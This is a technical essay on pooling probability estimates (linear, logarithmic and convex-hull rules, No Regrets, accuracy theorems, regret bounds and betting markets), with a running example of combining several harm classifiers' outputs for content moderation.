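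With only two outcomes, Cauchy's equation never arises in the proof, because no pair of disjoint events leaves probability over for a third. The only remaining requirement is that the pooled probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" sum to one, and many formulas satisfy it. Averaging the log odds does, because swapping the two labels only reverses the sign of each log odds.

For a single yes/no label, the logarithmic pool therefore passes all of these tests, provided that members never report exactly 0 and exactly 1 for the same event. Its result depends only on the members' probabilities for the label. Because it averages log odds, the pooled probability lies between the lowest and highest reports, and equals the shared value when all members agree. Updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling, and with a count, so does any grouping of the members. The linear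 pool with fixed weights still fails the updating test, so on questions of order alone the logarithmic pool is the better choice here. The restriction to two outcomes does not help the multiplicative pool, which still gives 0.0014 when three classifiers all report 0.10.

Many moderation systems apply several yes/no labels to the same request, but the exception covers only one label at a time. If an operator pools "fraud", "violence" and "fraud or violence" separately by averaging log odds, the three results may be inconsistent, as in Mennen's example of 32.5%, 32.5% and 67.5%, where the third probability exceeds the sum of the first two. To get consistent probabilities, the operator has to pool over all combinations of the labels, and the impossibility applies again when there are three or more outcomes.

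Dietrich and List's theorems also allow non-linear pooling when the events form a chain, each contained in the next, as on a scale of severity. Suppose two classifiers grade requests as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and the operator uses only the probabilities of "at least mildly harmful" and "severely harmful". The operator can average the log odds of each threshold separately. Neither classifier gives the higher threshold more probability than the lower one, and averaging preserves that order, so the results always form a proper probability function. If one classifier gives the two thresholds 0.5 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.7, the pooled values are 0.75 and 0.5, both within the range of the reports. But the pooled probability of "mildly harmful" is 0.25, although both classifiers gave it 0.2.

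## Proofs about bets judged in advance by the members

Elkin (2021), in *Regret Averse Opinion Aggregation*, proposed a criterion called No Regrets for the bets a group makes using its pooled probabilities. A group meets it if no bet at the group's prices has an expected loss under any member's own probabilities. The tests of order do not check this, because they only compare a pooling rule's results with one another. Every rule that returns a single number fails No Regrets when members disagree, while the convex hull passes. How much this favours the hull depends on which other rules pass and on what the group loses by refusing bets.

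### The regret of buying and of selling

Suppose a member with probability p considers buying the earlier ticket, which pays 1 if a request is harmful, at price u. The purchase gains 1 − u with probability p and loses u with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − u) − (1 − p)u = p − u.

Not buying is worth zero. Buying therefore has an expected loss of u − p if the price is above p, and no expected loss otherwise:

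regret of buying at u = max(u − p, 0).

A seller receives u and pays out 1 with probability p, so selling is worth u − p, and

regret of selling at u = max(p − u, 0).

Both quantities are available before the outcome is known. A classifier's "regret" is only a number computed from its output. At the equal-weight linear pool's price of 0.24, the three classifiers have these regrets.

| Classifier | Probability of harm | Regret of buying at 0.24 | Regret of selling at 0.24 |
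|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |

No Regrets requires every member to have zero regret when the group buys at its highest buying price and when it sells at its lowest selling price. This must hold for every event and every set of reports. If the pool is a single number, the two prices are the same.

### Why one price fails and two can pass

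Suppose the lowest report for an event is a and the highest is b, with a below b. Some member regrets buying at price u unless u is at most a, and some member regrets selling at u unless u is at least b. No price satisfies both conditions. Elkin proved this for linear pools, and Elkin and Pettigrew extended it to logarithmic and multiplicative ones. The proof does not depend on how the group sets its price, so it covers every rule that produces a single number, even one that copies a single member.

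Changing the price lowers some regrets but raises others. The logarithmic pool's price of 0.13 lowers A's regret of buying to 0.11 but raises C's regret of selling to 0.47. At the multiplicative pool's price of 0.003, all three members regret selling and none regrets buying. A member's two regrets add to the distance between the price and its own probability. Total regret is therefore smallest at the median report, 0.10, and the largest single regret is smallest at the midpoint of the range, 0.31.

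The hull's buying price is a and its selling price is b. Every member's probability lies between a and b, so both regrets are zero for all members.

Elkin also considers a defender of linear pooling who asks only that nobody regret buying. If the members all disagree, the pooled price must then equal the lowest report, which a linear pool returns only if the lowest member has all the weight. Classifier A would set the price at 0.02, and C's regret over selling would rise to 0.58. When the demand applies to every event, it also rules out regretted sales, because selling a ticket on "harmful" for 0.24 has the same payoffs as buying a ticket on "harmless" for 0.76.

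### What else passes

A group that quotes the range 0 to 1 for every event also satisfies No Regrets. It buys tickets only when they are free and sells them only for their full payout, so no member can expect a loss. No Regrets requires only that the buying price be no higher than the lowest report and the selling price no lower than the highest. Boundedness keeps the pooled range inside the range of the reports, so the buying price can't be below the lowest report and the selling price can't be above the highest. Together, the two conditions fix the prices at the lowest and highest reports, 0.02 and 0.60.

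The two tests do not determine which functions belong between the lowest and highest values. The list of the members' functions has the same lowest and highest values as the hull, so it also passes both tests. With three or more outcomes, so does a larger set than the hull, made up of every function that keeps each event between its lowest and highest reported probability. In Neyman's weather example, that set includes the forecast (60%, 20%, 20%). Elkin assumes convexity only for mathematical convenience, and would leave out the averages if, say, a group learned that a coin's chance of heads was exactly 0.6 or exactly 0.7. No Regrets thus supports quoting two prices, but gives no reason to prefer the hull to the list.

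### The cost of refusing a bet

Elkin supports the criterion with a story about a couple buying a used car. One of them thinks it is worth the asking price of $10,000, and the other thinks it is worth no more than $6,000. They compromise and pay $8,000. A neighbour who appraises cars then tells them it is worth at most $6,000. The partner with the lower valuation regretted the price in advance, and heeding that regret would have saved them money. But the story depends on the lower valuation being right. If the car had been worth $10,000, heeding the regret would have made them miss the chance to buy it for $2,000 less than its value.

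Elkin replies that regret at missing a good bet arises only once the outcome is known, and so is a different kind of regret. It is hard to see why, since classifier C can compute the expected cost of refusing in advance, just as it can compute the other regrets. By its own probability, C expects to gain 0.36 from buying at 0.24, so refusing has an expected cost of 0.36. The regret functions leave this cost out because they cover only the bets that a group makes. If they also covered refusals, no rule could pass, because whenever someone offers to trade at a price strictly between the lowest and the highest report, the member with the lowest report regrets buying, and the member with the highest regrets both selling and refusing to buy.

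*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992) discusses a rule of Leonard Savage's that counts both kinds of cost. For each action, the rule finds how far each member expects it to fall short of the action that member thinks best. It then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose a seller offers the ticket at 0.10 and the group can only buy or refuse. Buying has an expected shortfall of 0.08 for A and none for the others, while refusing has one of 0.50 for C, so the group buys under Savage's rule. It would buy at any price below 0.31, whereas under the hull rule it would refuse at any price above 0.02.

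Elkin also cites experiments on how people trade. Weaver and Frederick told participants that a box of candy cost $4.00 at a nearby cinema. Those who owned a box wanted $2.88 for it on average, and those who did not would pay $1.54. The experimenters attribute this gap to an aversion to bad deals. Keller, Sarin and Sounderpandian found that pairs of people would pay less than individuals for a bet with unknown odds. These results make the criterion psychologically plausible, but they do not show that a group ought to follow it. Elkin leaves open whether groups avoid bad deals as individuals do.

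Elkin and Pettigrew call the criterion quite strong, and defend it mainly for members who are equally competent or for groups that are liable for their decisions. An operator of safety classifiers may well be liable. But the operator must answer the request, block it or pay someone to review it, and none of these is like declining a bet, which carries no risk of loss.

### Options that every member rejects

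A more modest requirement, a version of the Pareto condition from economics, is that the group should not prefer one option when every member expects another to do better. Linear pools meet this requirement if the members share the same gains and losses, because the pool's expected value for each option is the weighted average of the members' expected values. Elkin and Pettigrew use a 1995 theorem by Philippe Mongin to show that no other single-valued rule meets it.

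The logarithmic pool fails in the weather example because a group that uses it would take a bet that both of its members would turn down. The forecasters give sun, cloud and rain the probabilities (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%), and their equal-weight logarithmic pool is (75%, 15%, 10%). The bet wins 2 if it is sunny, loses 3 if it is cloudy and loses 7 if it rains. The two forecasters expect to lose 0.16 and 0.05, but the group expects to gain 0.35.

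Such a bet exists whenever the pooled function lies outside the hull. A flat boundary then separates the function from the hull, and its slope in each direction gives the payoffs. For a single yes/no label, the hull is the range from the lowest report to the highest. The logarithmic pool's 0.13 for the three classifiers is within this range, but the multiplicative pool's 0.003 is below it and so exposes the operator to such a bet.

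If the members value outcomes differently, even a linear pool can reject a bet that every member favours. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Jasper and Kamal do not know whether a film is a nature documentary or a heist story. Jasper gives "documentary" a probability of 3/4, and would value a documentary at 3 and a heist at −5. Kamal's probabilities and values are the reverse. Each expects a value of 1 from going to the cinema, against 0 for staying at home. Their averaged probability is 1/2, which gives going an expected value of −1 by either person's tastes. The operator of several classifiers avoids this problem by using one table of losses for all of them.

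### Pettigrew's accuracy theorem

Richard Pettigrew proved a parallel result about accuracy for continuous proper scores that add up the errors over events, such as the Brier score. There is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate than the pooled function if and only if the pooled function lies outside the hull.

The proof is simplest for the Brier score, summed over the outcomes. A member with function P expects a forecast Q to score worse than P itself by exactly

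the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))² over all outcomes x,

which is the squared distance between P and Q. Each member therefore expects closer forecasts to do better. If Q lies outside the hull, let R be the nearest point in the hull. The plane through R at right angles to the line from Q to R has Q on one side and the whole hull on the other side or on the plane itself, so every member is closer to R than to Q. Now suppose instead that Q is a weighted average of the members, and compare it with any other forecast Q′. The weighted average of the members' squared distances to Q′ exceeds the same average for Q by the squared distance between Q and Q′. At least one member must then expect Q′ to do worse. For other proper scores, a different measure of distance replaces the squared one, and the geometry carries over.

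In the weather example, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give a linear pool of (70%, 15.3%, 14.7%). Compared with the logarithmic pool, this lowers the squared distance from 0.070 to 0.064 for the first forecaster and from 0.020 to 0.016 for the second. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the linear pool is (69%, 17.4%, 13.6%), and each forecaster also expects it to have a lower log loss than the logarithmic pool. This does not contradict Neyman and Roughgarden's pairing of the log score with the logarithmic pool, because their method does not depend on which forecast each member expects to do best.

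The theorem does not choose the weights, and a pool that copies one member satisfies its condition. It also relies on expected scores calculated from each member's own probability, without the others' reports. Suppose two classifiers start from a probability of 0.5, use independent evidence, and each arrive at 0.8. Combining their evidence gives 0.94. Under either classifier's own probability, 0.94 has a worse expected score than 0.8, but only because that probability leaves out the other's evidence, which would raise it to 0.94.

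The same distinction applies to Christensen's example of the two doctors who are 97% and 96% confident of a dosage. Elkin replies that the colleague thinks an incorrect dose slightly more likely than the first doctor does, so the colleague's opinion cannot be a reason for the first doctor to think an incorrect dose less likely. This reply is convincing if both doctors judged the same evidence. But if they ran separate tests, the combined evidence can justify more confidence than either of them has.

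The theorem gives a partial argument about set-valued pools. The hull consists of exactly those functions that no alternative beats in every member's expectation. As Elkin and Pettigrew observe, this counts against any set that includes functions outside the hull, such as the larger set that also passed No Regrets and Boundedness. It counts less clearly against a set that omits part of the hull, since every function on the bare list is in the hull, and so is a single linear pool. The theorem also compares functions one at a time, so without a proper score for whole sets, it cannot show whether the range from 0.02 to 0.60 is more or less accurate than the number 0.24.

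### Shared judgements of independence

Two events are independent under a probability function if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two members both treat X and Y as independent. The first gives each event 0.2, so it gives the pair 0.04. The second gives each event 0.8 and the pair 0.64. The equal-weight average gives X and Y 0.5 each and the pair 0.34, but independence would require 0.25.

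For members P and Q with weights w and 1 − w, the gap is

w(1 − w) · [P(X) − Q(X)] · [P(Y) − Q(Y)],

which here is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. It vanishes only if one member has all the weight or the members agree about X or about Y. Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to work by Robert Laddaga in 1977 and by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner in 1983.

Suppose two unrelated users each send a request, and a linear pool of two classifiers gives each request a 0.5 probability of being harmful. If the operator learns that the first request was harmful and updates the pool, the probability for the second rises to 0.68, although neither classifier's own probability would change. This is reasonable if the operator is unsure which classifier to trust, because the first request is evidence for the classifier that gave 0.8, and Raiffa's formula raises that classifier's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. It is an error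 if the pool is supposed to express what the classifiers jointly imply about the two users. Lehrer and Wagner regarded such dependences as artefacts of the formula that would seldom interest anyone.

Elkin and Pettigrew write that no multiplicative rule preserves independence unless it adopts one member's probabilities. This is true in general, but not when the only outcomes are the four combinations of X and Y. In the example, the logarithmic pool gives each combination 0.25, so X and Y remain independent. They stop being independent if "both harmful" is split into two kinds, and the first member divides its probability between them 90 to 10 and the second 10 to 90. The logarithmic pool then gives "both harmful" a probability of 0.167, whereas the product of its probabilities for X and Y is 0.198.

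The hull contains the linear pool, so it contains functions under which X and Y are dependent. Stewart and Quintana reply that the hull still preserves a related property, irrelevance. The range for Y is 0.2 to 0.8 both before and after anyone learns about X. De Campos and Moral (1995) explain in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities* that definitions of independence that coincide for a single probability function differ for convex sets.

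### From dependence to losing bets

Kyburg and Pittarelli argue that these artefacts can cost money. Suppose someone knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5 and that its tosses are independent. The average of the functions for 0.1 and 0.5 gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. At those prices, this person will pay $13 for a ticket that returns $100 on two heads. The same person will also sell, for $25.50, a ticket that returns $150 on heads followed by tails. If the true chance of heads is p, the expected loss in dollars from the two bets is

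150p − 250p² − 12.5.

The loss is zero at 0.1 and 0.5, positive between them, and greatest at 0.3, where it is $10. Kyburg and Pittarelli call such a person "booked in expectation". The loss is an average over many rounds, and the person may win any single round; two heads, for example, bring in $112.50.

The argument is weaker against a group whose two members put the coin's chance at 0.1 and 0.5. Bets that are fair under an average of the members' functions cannot have a negative expected value for both members, and here both expect to break even. The loss occurs only if the coin's true chance is a value neither member proposed. The argument also does not affect a group that trades at the hull's two prices. That group would refuse both bets, because it would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and ask at least $37.50 for the second.

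Elkin and Pettigrew give a version in which the loss is guaranteed. Bill and Sue both consider a coin toss and the weather independent of each other. Bill gives heads a probability of 0.25 and rain 0.7, and Sue gives heads 0.6 and rain 0.4.

| Outcome | Bill | Sue | Average of the two | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and rain | 0.175 | 0.24 | 0.2075 | 0.23375 |
| Tails and rain | 0.525 | 0.16 | 0.3425 | 0.31625 |
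| Heads and dry | 0.075 | 0.36 | 0.2175 | 0.19125 |
| Tails and dry | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.2325 | 0.25875 |

Bill and Sue pool linearly, so they accept the prices in the "average" column. They also accept those in the "product" column, because they still hold that the coin and the weather are independent. A bookmaker buys four tickets from them, one on each outcome, at the lower of the two prices. Each ticket pays $1,000 if its outcome occurs. The tickets cost $947.50 in total and exactly one pays out, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens.

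This loss comes from using two sets of prices at once. The prices in each column sum to one, so a group that uses only one column is safe from a guaranteed loss. Linear poolers can therefore protect themselves by using only the average column and giving up their shared judgement that the events are independent. Doing so discards useful information if that judgement rests on good causal knowledge, as it does for a coin and the weather.

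### Leaving out the averages

In their later paper *Set-based Bayesianism*, Kyburg and Pittarelli (1996) propose sets of probability functions that need not be convex. For the coin, the set would contain one function for each chance between 0.1 and 0.5, and the tosses would be independent under every function. As a remedy for groups, Elkin and Pettigrew consider a smaller set that contains only the members' own functions. This set preserves independence and passes No Regrets, but it contains no compromises between members. If one member puts the chance at 0.1 and another at 0.5, the group's set has no function that puts it at 0.3.

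The choice between the list and the hull can change a decision. Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. Suppose, as before, that answering a harmful request has a loss of 4 and blocking a harmless one a loss of 1, and that human review always has a loss of 0.5. Answering is best at classifier A's 0.02 and B's 0.10, and blocking is best at C's 0.60, so the rule permits only those two options when applied to the list. The hull also contains 0.24, where review is best because answering has an expected loss of 0.96 and blocking 0.76, so the rule permits review as well.

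Kyburg and Pittarelli regard extra options of this kind as needless indecision, since they are not the best choice under any member. In this example, though, review seems a sensible response to classifiers that disagree, and it seems perverse to exclude it because each classifier is confident on its own. Levi argues similarly for keeping every compromise open. The cautious rule that compares worst cases avoids the dispute. It picks review whether or not the set includes the averages, because review's loss of 0.50 is below the worst-case loss for answering or blocking.

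### Extreme members and missing weights

Adding a member can widen the hull's range but never narrow it, as Nau objected. If the members' reports are independent and uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 0.3, the expected width of the range is 0.067 with two members and 0.16 with nine. As members join, the average becomes more stable, but a group that quotes the hull's prices accepts fewer bets. Stewart and Quintana reply that common ground shrinks as more people join. That is a fair answer if the group wants common ground, but it doesn't help an operator who added classifiers to get a better estimate.

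A single extreme member, such as a faulty classifier that always returns 0.99, would stretch the range to 0.02 to 0.99. It would also move the linear pool from 0.24 to 0.43, but giving the classifier a smaller weight would limit that effect. Elkin and Pettigrew add that an expert who knows the group's rule can exploit it by submitting a number close to 0 or 1 that opposes the general view. The bare list of estimates is equally vulnerable.

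Weights cannot solve this problem without violating No Regrets. Suppose the operator keeps only the weighted averages of the original three reports that give every classifier a weight of at least 0.2. The range shrinks to between 0.152 and 0.384, but buying at the lower price now has an expected loss of 0.132 under A's estimate, and selling at the upper price has an expected loss of 0.216 under C's. Any rule that narrows the range violates No Regrets, because the condition requires the buying price to be no higher than any member's estimate and the selling price to be no lower, however poor that member's record.

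An example from Kyburg and Pittarelli shows how much information this can waste. A man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, and they give New Jersey probabilities of 0.85 and 0.90. He then asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first professor is certain that he is not, and the second is certain that he is. The second professor no longer deserves equal weight, yet the hull for New Jersey is still 0.85 to 0.90. Kyburg and Pittarelli use the example against linear pools with fixed weights, but a linear pooler can at least change the weights.

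Stewart and Quintana answer that a group need not seek consensus with someone it considers badly informed, and that a modest member can adjust its own opinion before pooling. They also distinguish finding common ground from using opinions as evidence. An outsider who wants to learn from experts should apply Bayes' rule, with likelihoods that reflect each expert's reliability. For an operator, the first reply means removing a faulty classifier before forming the hull, so the operator must give each classifier either zero weight or a full veto. That choice requires evidence about each classifier's record, which No Regrets does not use.

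## Proofs about losses counted after the outcomes

Regret after the fact is a pool's total loss over many rounds minus the total loss of the best member, or of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight. It differs from No Regrets, which uses each member's own probabilities to evaluate a bet before the outcome is known. A linear pool always fails No Regrets when its members disagree, but if its weights change from round to round, its regret after the fact can stay below a small constant, whatever the outcomes are.

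### A bound that does not grow with the number of rounds

Suppose that N members each report a probability in every round, and the outcome becomes known at the end of the round. Member i's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes, Pᵢ, is the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened in each round. Its total log loss is Lᵢ = −ln Pᵢ. Now give the members starting weights that sum to one, and let the pool's probability for the sequence be

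P = w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ.

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

P ≥ wᵢPᵢ.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the pool's total log loss, L:

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With N members and equal starting weights, the pool's total loss exceeds the best member's by at most ln N, regardless of the number of rounds. For eight members, this bound is about 2.08.

The operator gets the pool's probability for outcome t by dividing P for the first t outcomes by P for the first t − 1. This probability is a linear pool in which each member's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it gave to the earlier outcomes, so the operator is applying Raiffa's formula after every round. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) call this the Bayes mixture predictor. The proof assumes nothing about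 the members or how the outcomes arise, so it holds even if the members share all their errors and an adversary chooses the outcomes.

Here are three rounds with the three safety classifiers, starting from equal weights.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Reports of A, B, C | Pool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.24 | Harmful |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.83 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.61 | Harmless |
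| 3 | 0.07, 0.29, 0.65 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.27 | Harmless |
| Afterwards | 0.09, 0.37, 0.53 | | | |

Classifier C gains most of the weight in the first round and loses some of it in the next two. The total log losses are 3.97 for A, 2.58 for B, 2.23 for C and 2.69 for the pool. The pool's regret is 0.47, well under ln 3 = 1.10. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) point out in *Bayesian Ensembling* that the regret exactly equals the logarithm of the ratio of the best member's final weight to its starting weight, which here is ln(0.533/0.333) = 0.47. The regret approaches ln N only when the best member ends up with nearly all the weight.

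A linear pool with fixed weights has no such guarantee. Suppose C gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.99 in every round, and A and B give it 0.01. A fixed equal-weight pool gives it 0.337 and loses about 1.08 more than C per round, or 108 more over a hundred rounds. The total loss of the pool with changing weights never exceeds C's by more than 1.10.

No pooling method can guarantee a total loss less than ln N above the best member's for every possible set of N members. With eight members and three yes/no rounds, each member can be certain of a different one of the eight possible sequences. The pool's probabilities for these sequences sum to one, so at least one sequence gets 1/8 or less. If that sequence occurs, the pool loses at least ln 8 and the member that was certain of it loses nothing.

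The guaranteed regret can be smaller when the members are less extreme. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) restates Yuri Shtarkov's 1987 result that the smallest regret any method can guarantee is the logarithm of a total, found by adding up the highest probability that any member gives to each possible sequence. For the three classifiers above, the total is 1.85 and its logarithm is 0.62. But the method that achieves this figure needs the reports for all three rounds in advance.

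### The same rule as a betting market

The changing weights also arise in a market where members bet against each other. Let wᵢ be member i's share of the group's money, and let the member divide its money between tickets on "harmful" and tickets on "harmless" in proportion to its probabilities. It spends wᵢpᵢ on "harmful". The price that balances the market is the total spent on "harmful",

m = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ,

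which is the linear pool with wealth as the weights. If the request turns out to be harmful, everyone's money goes to the holders of "harmful" tickets, and member i ends with wᵢpᵢ/m. That is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the probability that member i is right.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved these results for members who follow the Kelly criterion, the betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Holding one ticket of each kind is equivalent to holding cash, so only each member's net stake matters. At the first-round price of 0.24, A stakes 92% of its money on "harmless", B stakes 58% on "harmless" and C stakes 47% on "harmful". The request is harmful, so A and B lose their stakes, which total half of the group's money, to C. The members' shares become 0.03, 0.14 and 0.83, the weights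 in the second row of the table.

The bound on regret follows from the fact that money only changes hands. After all the rounds, member i owns a share of wᵢ multiplied by e to the power L − Lᵢ. No member can own more than everything, so L − Lᵢ is at most ln(1/wᵢ). (If the market price is the true probability, a member's wealth stays constant on average, which makes its growth factor an e-value.)

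The price of 0.24 fails the No Regrets test because the group acts as one trader, and some member dislikes whichever side it takes. In the market, by contrast, A sells and C buys at 0.24, and each expects a profit. The proof requires members to ignore what they could infer from the price about the others' information. A member who took the price fully into account might not bet at all.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market with 100 such bettors on an event with a true probability of 0.5. They drew the bettors' beliefs at random between 0 and 1. Although these beliefs never changed, the price followed the observed frequency of the event almost exactly over 150 rounds. They also studied bettors who stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, a common precaution. Such a bettor behaves as if its belief were a weighted average of its own probability and the price. When all the bettors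 staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price was more volatile and depended more on recent outcomes.

### Brier loss and other losses

The linear pool with changing weights achieves the best possible constant under log loss, but achieving the best constant under Brier loss requires a different rule. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) proves that one algorithm keeps its total Brier loss within ln N of the best member's, and that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap. This result uses the version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all outcomes.

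For each possible outcome, their algorithm computes each member's loss if that outcome happened, then sets an allowance equal to minus the logarithm of the weighted average of e^(−loss). It then finds a forecast whose own loss stays within the allowance whichever outcome occurs. For the three classifiers in round 1, the allowances are 1.03 for "harmful" and 0.20 for "harmless". The linear pool's forecast of 0.24 would lose 1.16 if the request were harmful, which exceeds the allowance. The algorithm instead forecasts 0.29, which loses 1.00 if the request is harmful and 0.17 if it is harmless. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm multiplies each member's weight by e^(−loss), so members with larger losses count for less. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) calls a loss "mixable" if a forecast within the allowances always exists.

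An operator who prefers a plain weighted average gets a weaker guarantee. For a yes/no event, the squared error of the single probability is half the score summed over both outcomes, so Vovk and Zhdanov's bound becomes half of ln N, or 1.04 for eight members. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) gives the standard bound for a weighted average with exponentially shrinking weights, which is 2 ln N for squared error, or 4.16 for eight members. Averaged over thousands of requests, either bound is very small.

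Vovk and Zhdanov tested their algorithm on the odds of eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and of four bookmakers for 10,087 tennis matches. Its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though the leader kept changing and some bookmakers were poor. The tennis results came near the theoretical bound, so the bound describes real data fairly well.

For other convex losses between 0 and 1, the bound on the pool's total excess loss usually grows with the square root of the number of rounds. In *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz weight each member by how much its average score to date exceeds the pool's, and ignore members that have done worse than the pool. After t rounds, the pool's average loss exceeds that of the best of n members by at most √(n/t). For eight members and 1,000 rounds, that is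 0.089 per round, compared with 0.002 for the log-loss bound.

They also describe a problem for operators who give classifiers separate weights for each kind of harm, so as to trust one on fraud and another on violence. Suppose the first has a perfect record on fraud, the second has a perfect record on violence, and each now gives its own category a probability of 1 for the same request. The pool then gives both fraud and violence a probability of 1. Rescaling the results to sum to one makes them coherent but destroys the guarantee. Operators can keep both coherence and the guarantee by averaging each classifier's score over all categories and giving each classifier a single weight.

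### The best member and the best weights

In the three rounds above, a fixed equal-weight average had a total log loss of 1.97, compared with 2.23 for the best member and 2.69 for the updated pool. The best fixed weights in hindsight are about 0.42 for A, zero for B and 0.58 for C, with a total loss of 1.86. B gets no weight, although its record is better than A's, because A's low reports complement C's high ones. A pool can therefore have low regret against the best member and still do much worse than a good mixture.

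Bayes' rule moves the weights towards the best single member, and over a long run one member usually ends up with almost everything. Waxman and colleagues compare it with stacking, which looks for the best mixture. Finding the weights for a linear pool under log loss is the same problem as choosing how to divide an investment among stocks each day, with the probability that a member gave to the outcome in the role of a stock's return. Some methods from that field have regret against the best fixed weights that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) describes a simple update whose regret is at most

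2√(TN ln N) + ln N

over T rounds with N members. For eight members and 1,000 rounds this is about 260, against 2.08 for Bayes' rule. The figures are not directly comparable, because the best mixture may be far better than the best member.

In one experiment in *Bayesian Ensembling*, 15 regression models each used a single variable, so none could match the process that produced the data. Stacking predicted much better than Bayesian weights. In another, one of the 15 models was correct, and stacking did nearly as well as Bayesian weights, which are ideal in that case. With 100 models of stock-market volatility, the median score was 3.46 for two stacking methods and 3.44 for Bayesian weights (higher is better). Soft-Bayes scored 3.31, although its worst-case guarantee needs the fewest assumptions. Waxman and colleagues suspect that about 1,000 rounds were too few for so many models.

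An operator who doesn't know which case applies can run both methods and combine their forecasts in a second Bayesian pool. By the same argument that gives the ln N bound, the second pool's loss is at most ln 2 more than that of either method. With eight classifiers, the second pool's regret against the best single classifier is at most ln 8 + ln 2 = 2.77.

### Matching the pool to the score

Weights are easier to learn if the pool suits the score. Neyman and Roughgarden's pairings of the Brier score with the linear pool and the log score with the logarithmic pool are two cases of what they call quasi-arithmetic pooling. For a proper score, let G(p) be the expected reward of a forecaster who believes and reports p, and let g be the gradient of G, which records how the reward varies with the outcome. The pooled forecast p* is the one that satisfies

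g(p*) = w₁g(p₁) + … + wₙg(pₙ).

Their main theorem compares the pool with a member drawn at random according to the weights. Of all possible forecasts, p* has the largest guaranteed improvement over that member's expected score, and the improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. The table gives the improvement for the three classifiers' first reports with equal weights.

| Pool and loss | Improvement if harmful | Improvement if harmless |
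|---|---|---|
| Linear, Brier | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Logarithmic, Brier | −0.112 | 0.106 |
| Linear, log loss | 0.815 | 0.073 |
| Logarithmic, log loss | 0.207 | 0.207 |

To prove that p* is optimal, suppose some other forecast q had a guaranteed improvement at least as large. The improvement of p* is the same for every outcome, so q would have to score at least as well as p* for every outcome. Someone who believed p* would then expect to score at least as well by reporting q, which a proper score rules out.

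*The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) shows that the logarithmic pool's log loss equals the members' weighted average log loss minus an amount that depends only on their reports, so the improvement is the same whatever the outcome. For the three classifiers, the geometric means of their probabilities add up to 0.813 before rescaling, so the improvement is −ln 0.813 = 0.207.

This argument for the logarithmic pool is weaker than it first appears. Under log loss, the linear pool's loss is 0.134 higher than the logarithmic pool's if the request is harmless, but 0.608 lower if it is harmful, so an operator who fears missing harmful requests might well prefer the linear pool. The theorem also compares the pool with a random member, so it does not show that the pool beats the best one. If exactly one classifier has the right probability, and the weights are the chances that it is A, B or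 C, then the linear pool has the lowest expected loss under every proper score.

The match makes the score of a quasi-arithmetic pool a concave function of its weights. The average of two sets of weights therefore scores at least as well as the average of their scores, and an operator can improve the weights by small steps without getting stuck at weights that are only locally best. A mismatched pool can lack this property. Suppose two members give an event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and it happens. Their Brier losses are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 0.25 and has a worse loss of 0.5625. The equal-weight linear pool, which matches the Brier score, gives 0.30 and has a loss of 0.49.

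Neyman and Roughgarden prove that, when the score is bounded, small steps along the gradient keep the regret against the best fixed weights to at most 3√N · M · √T, where M is the largest possible length of g. For three classifiers under the summed Brier score, the bound is about 10√T. The average regret per request is therefore at most about 0.10 after 10,000 requests and 0.01 after a million.

### Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool

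Log loss has no upper limit, so that theorem does not cover the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, show how an adversary can exploit this. Suppose an operator must choose weights for two members before seeing their reports, and gives the first member a weight of at least one half. The adversary can have the first member give an event a probability of e^(−T), where T is the total number of rounds, have the second give it 0.5, and make the event happen. The logarithmic pool then gives the event a probability of at most about e^(−T/2), so it loses at least about T/2 in that round. If the second member is perfect from then on, the pool can never make up the difference. With T = 100 and equal weights, the logarithmic pool loses about 50 in the first round, while the linear pool would give the event a probability of 0.25 and lose 1.39.

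The comparison between logarithmic and linear pooling is meaningful only if the operator chooses the weights before seeing the members' reports. An operator who already knew that two members report 90% and 50% could choose logarithmic weights that produce exactly 70%, the same result as a linear pool with equal weights.

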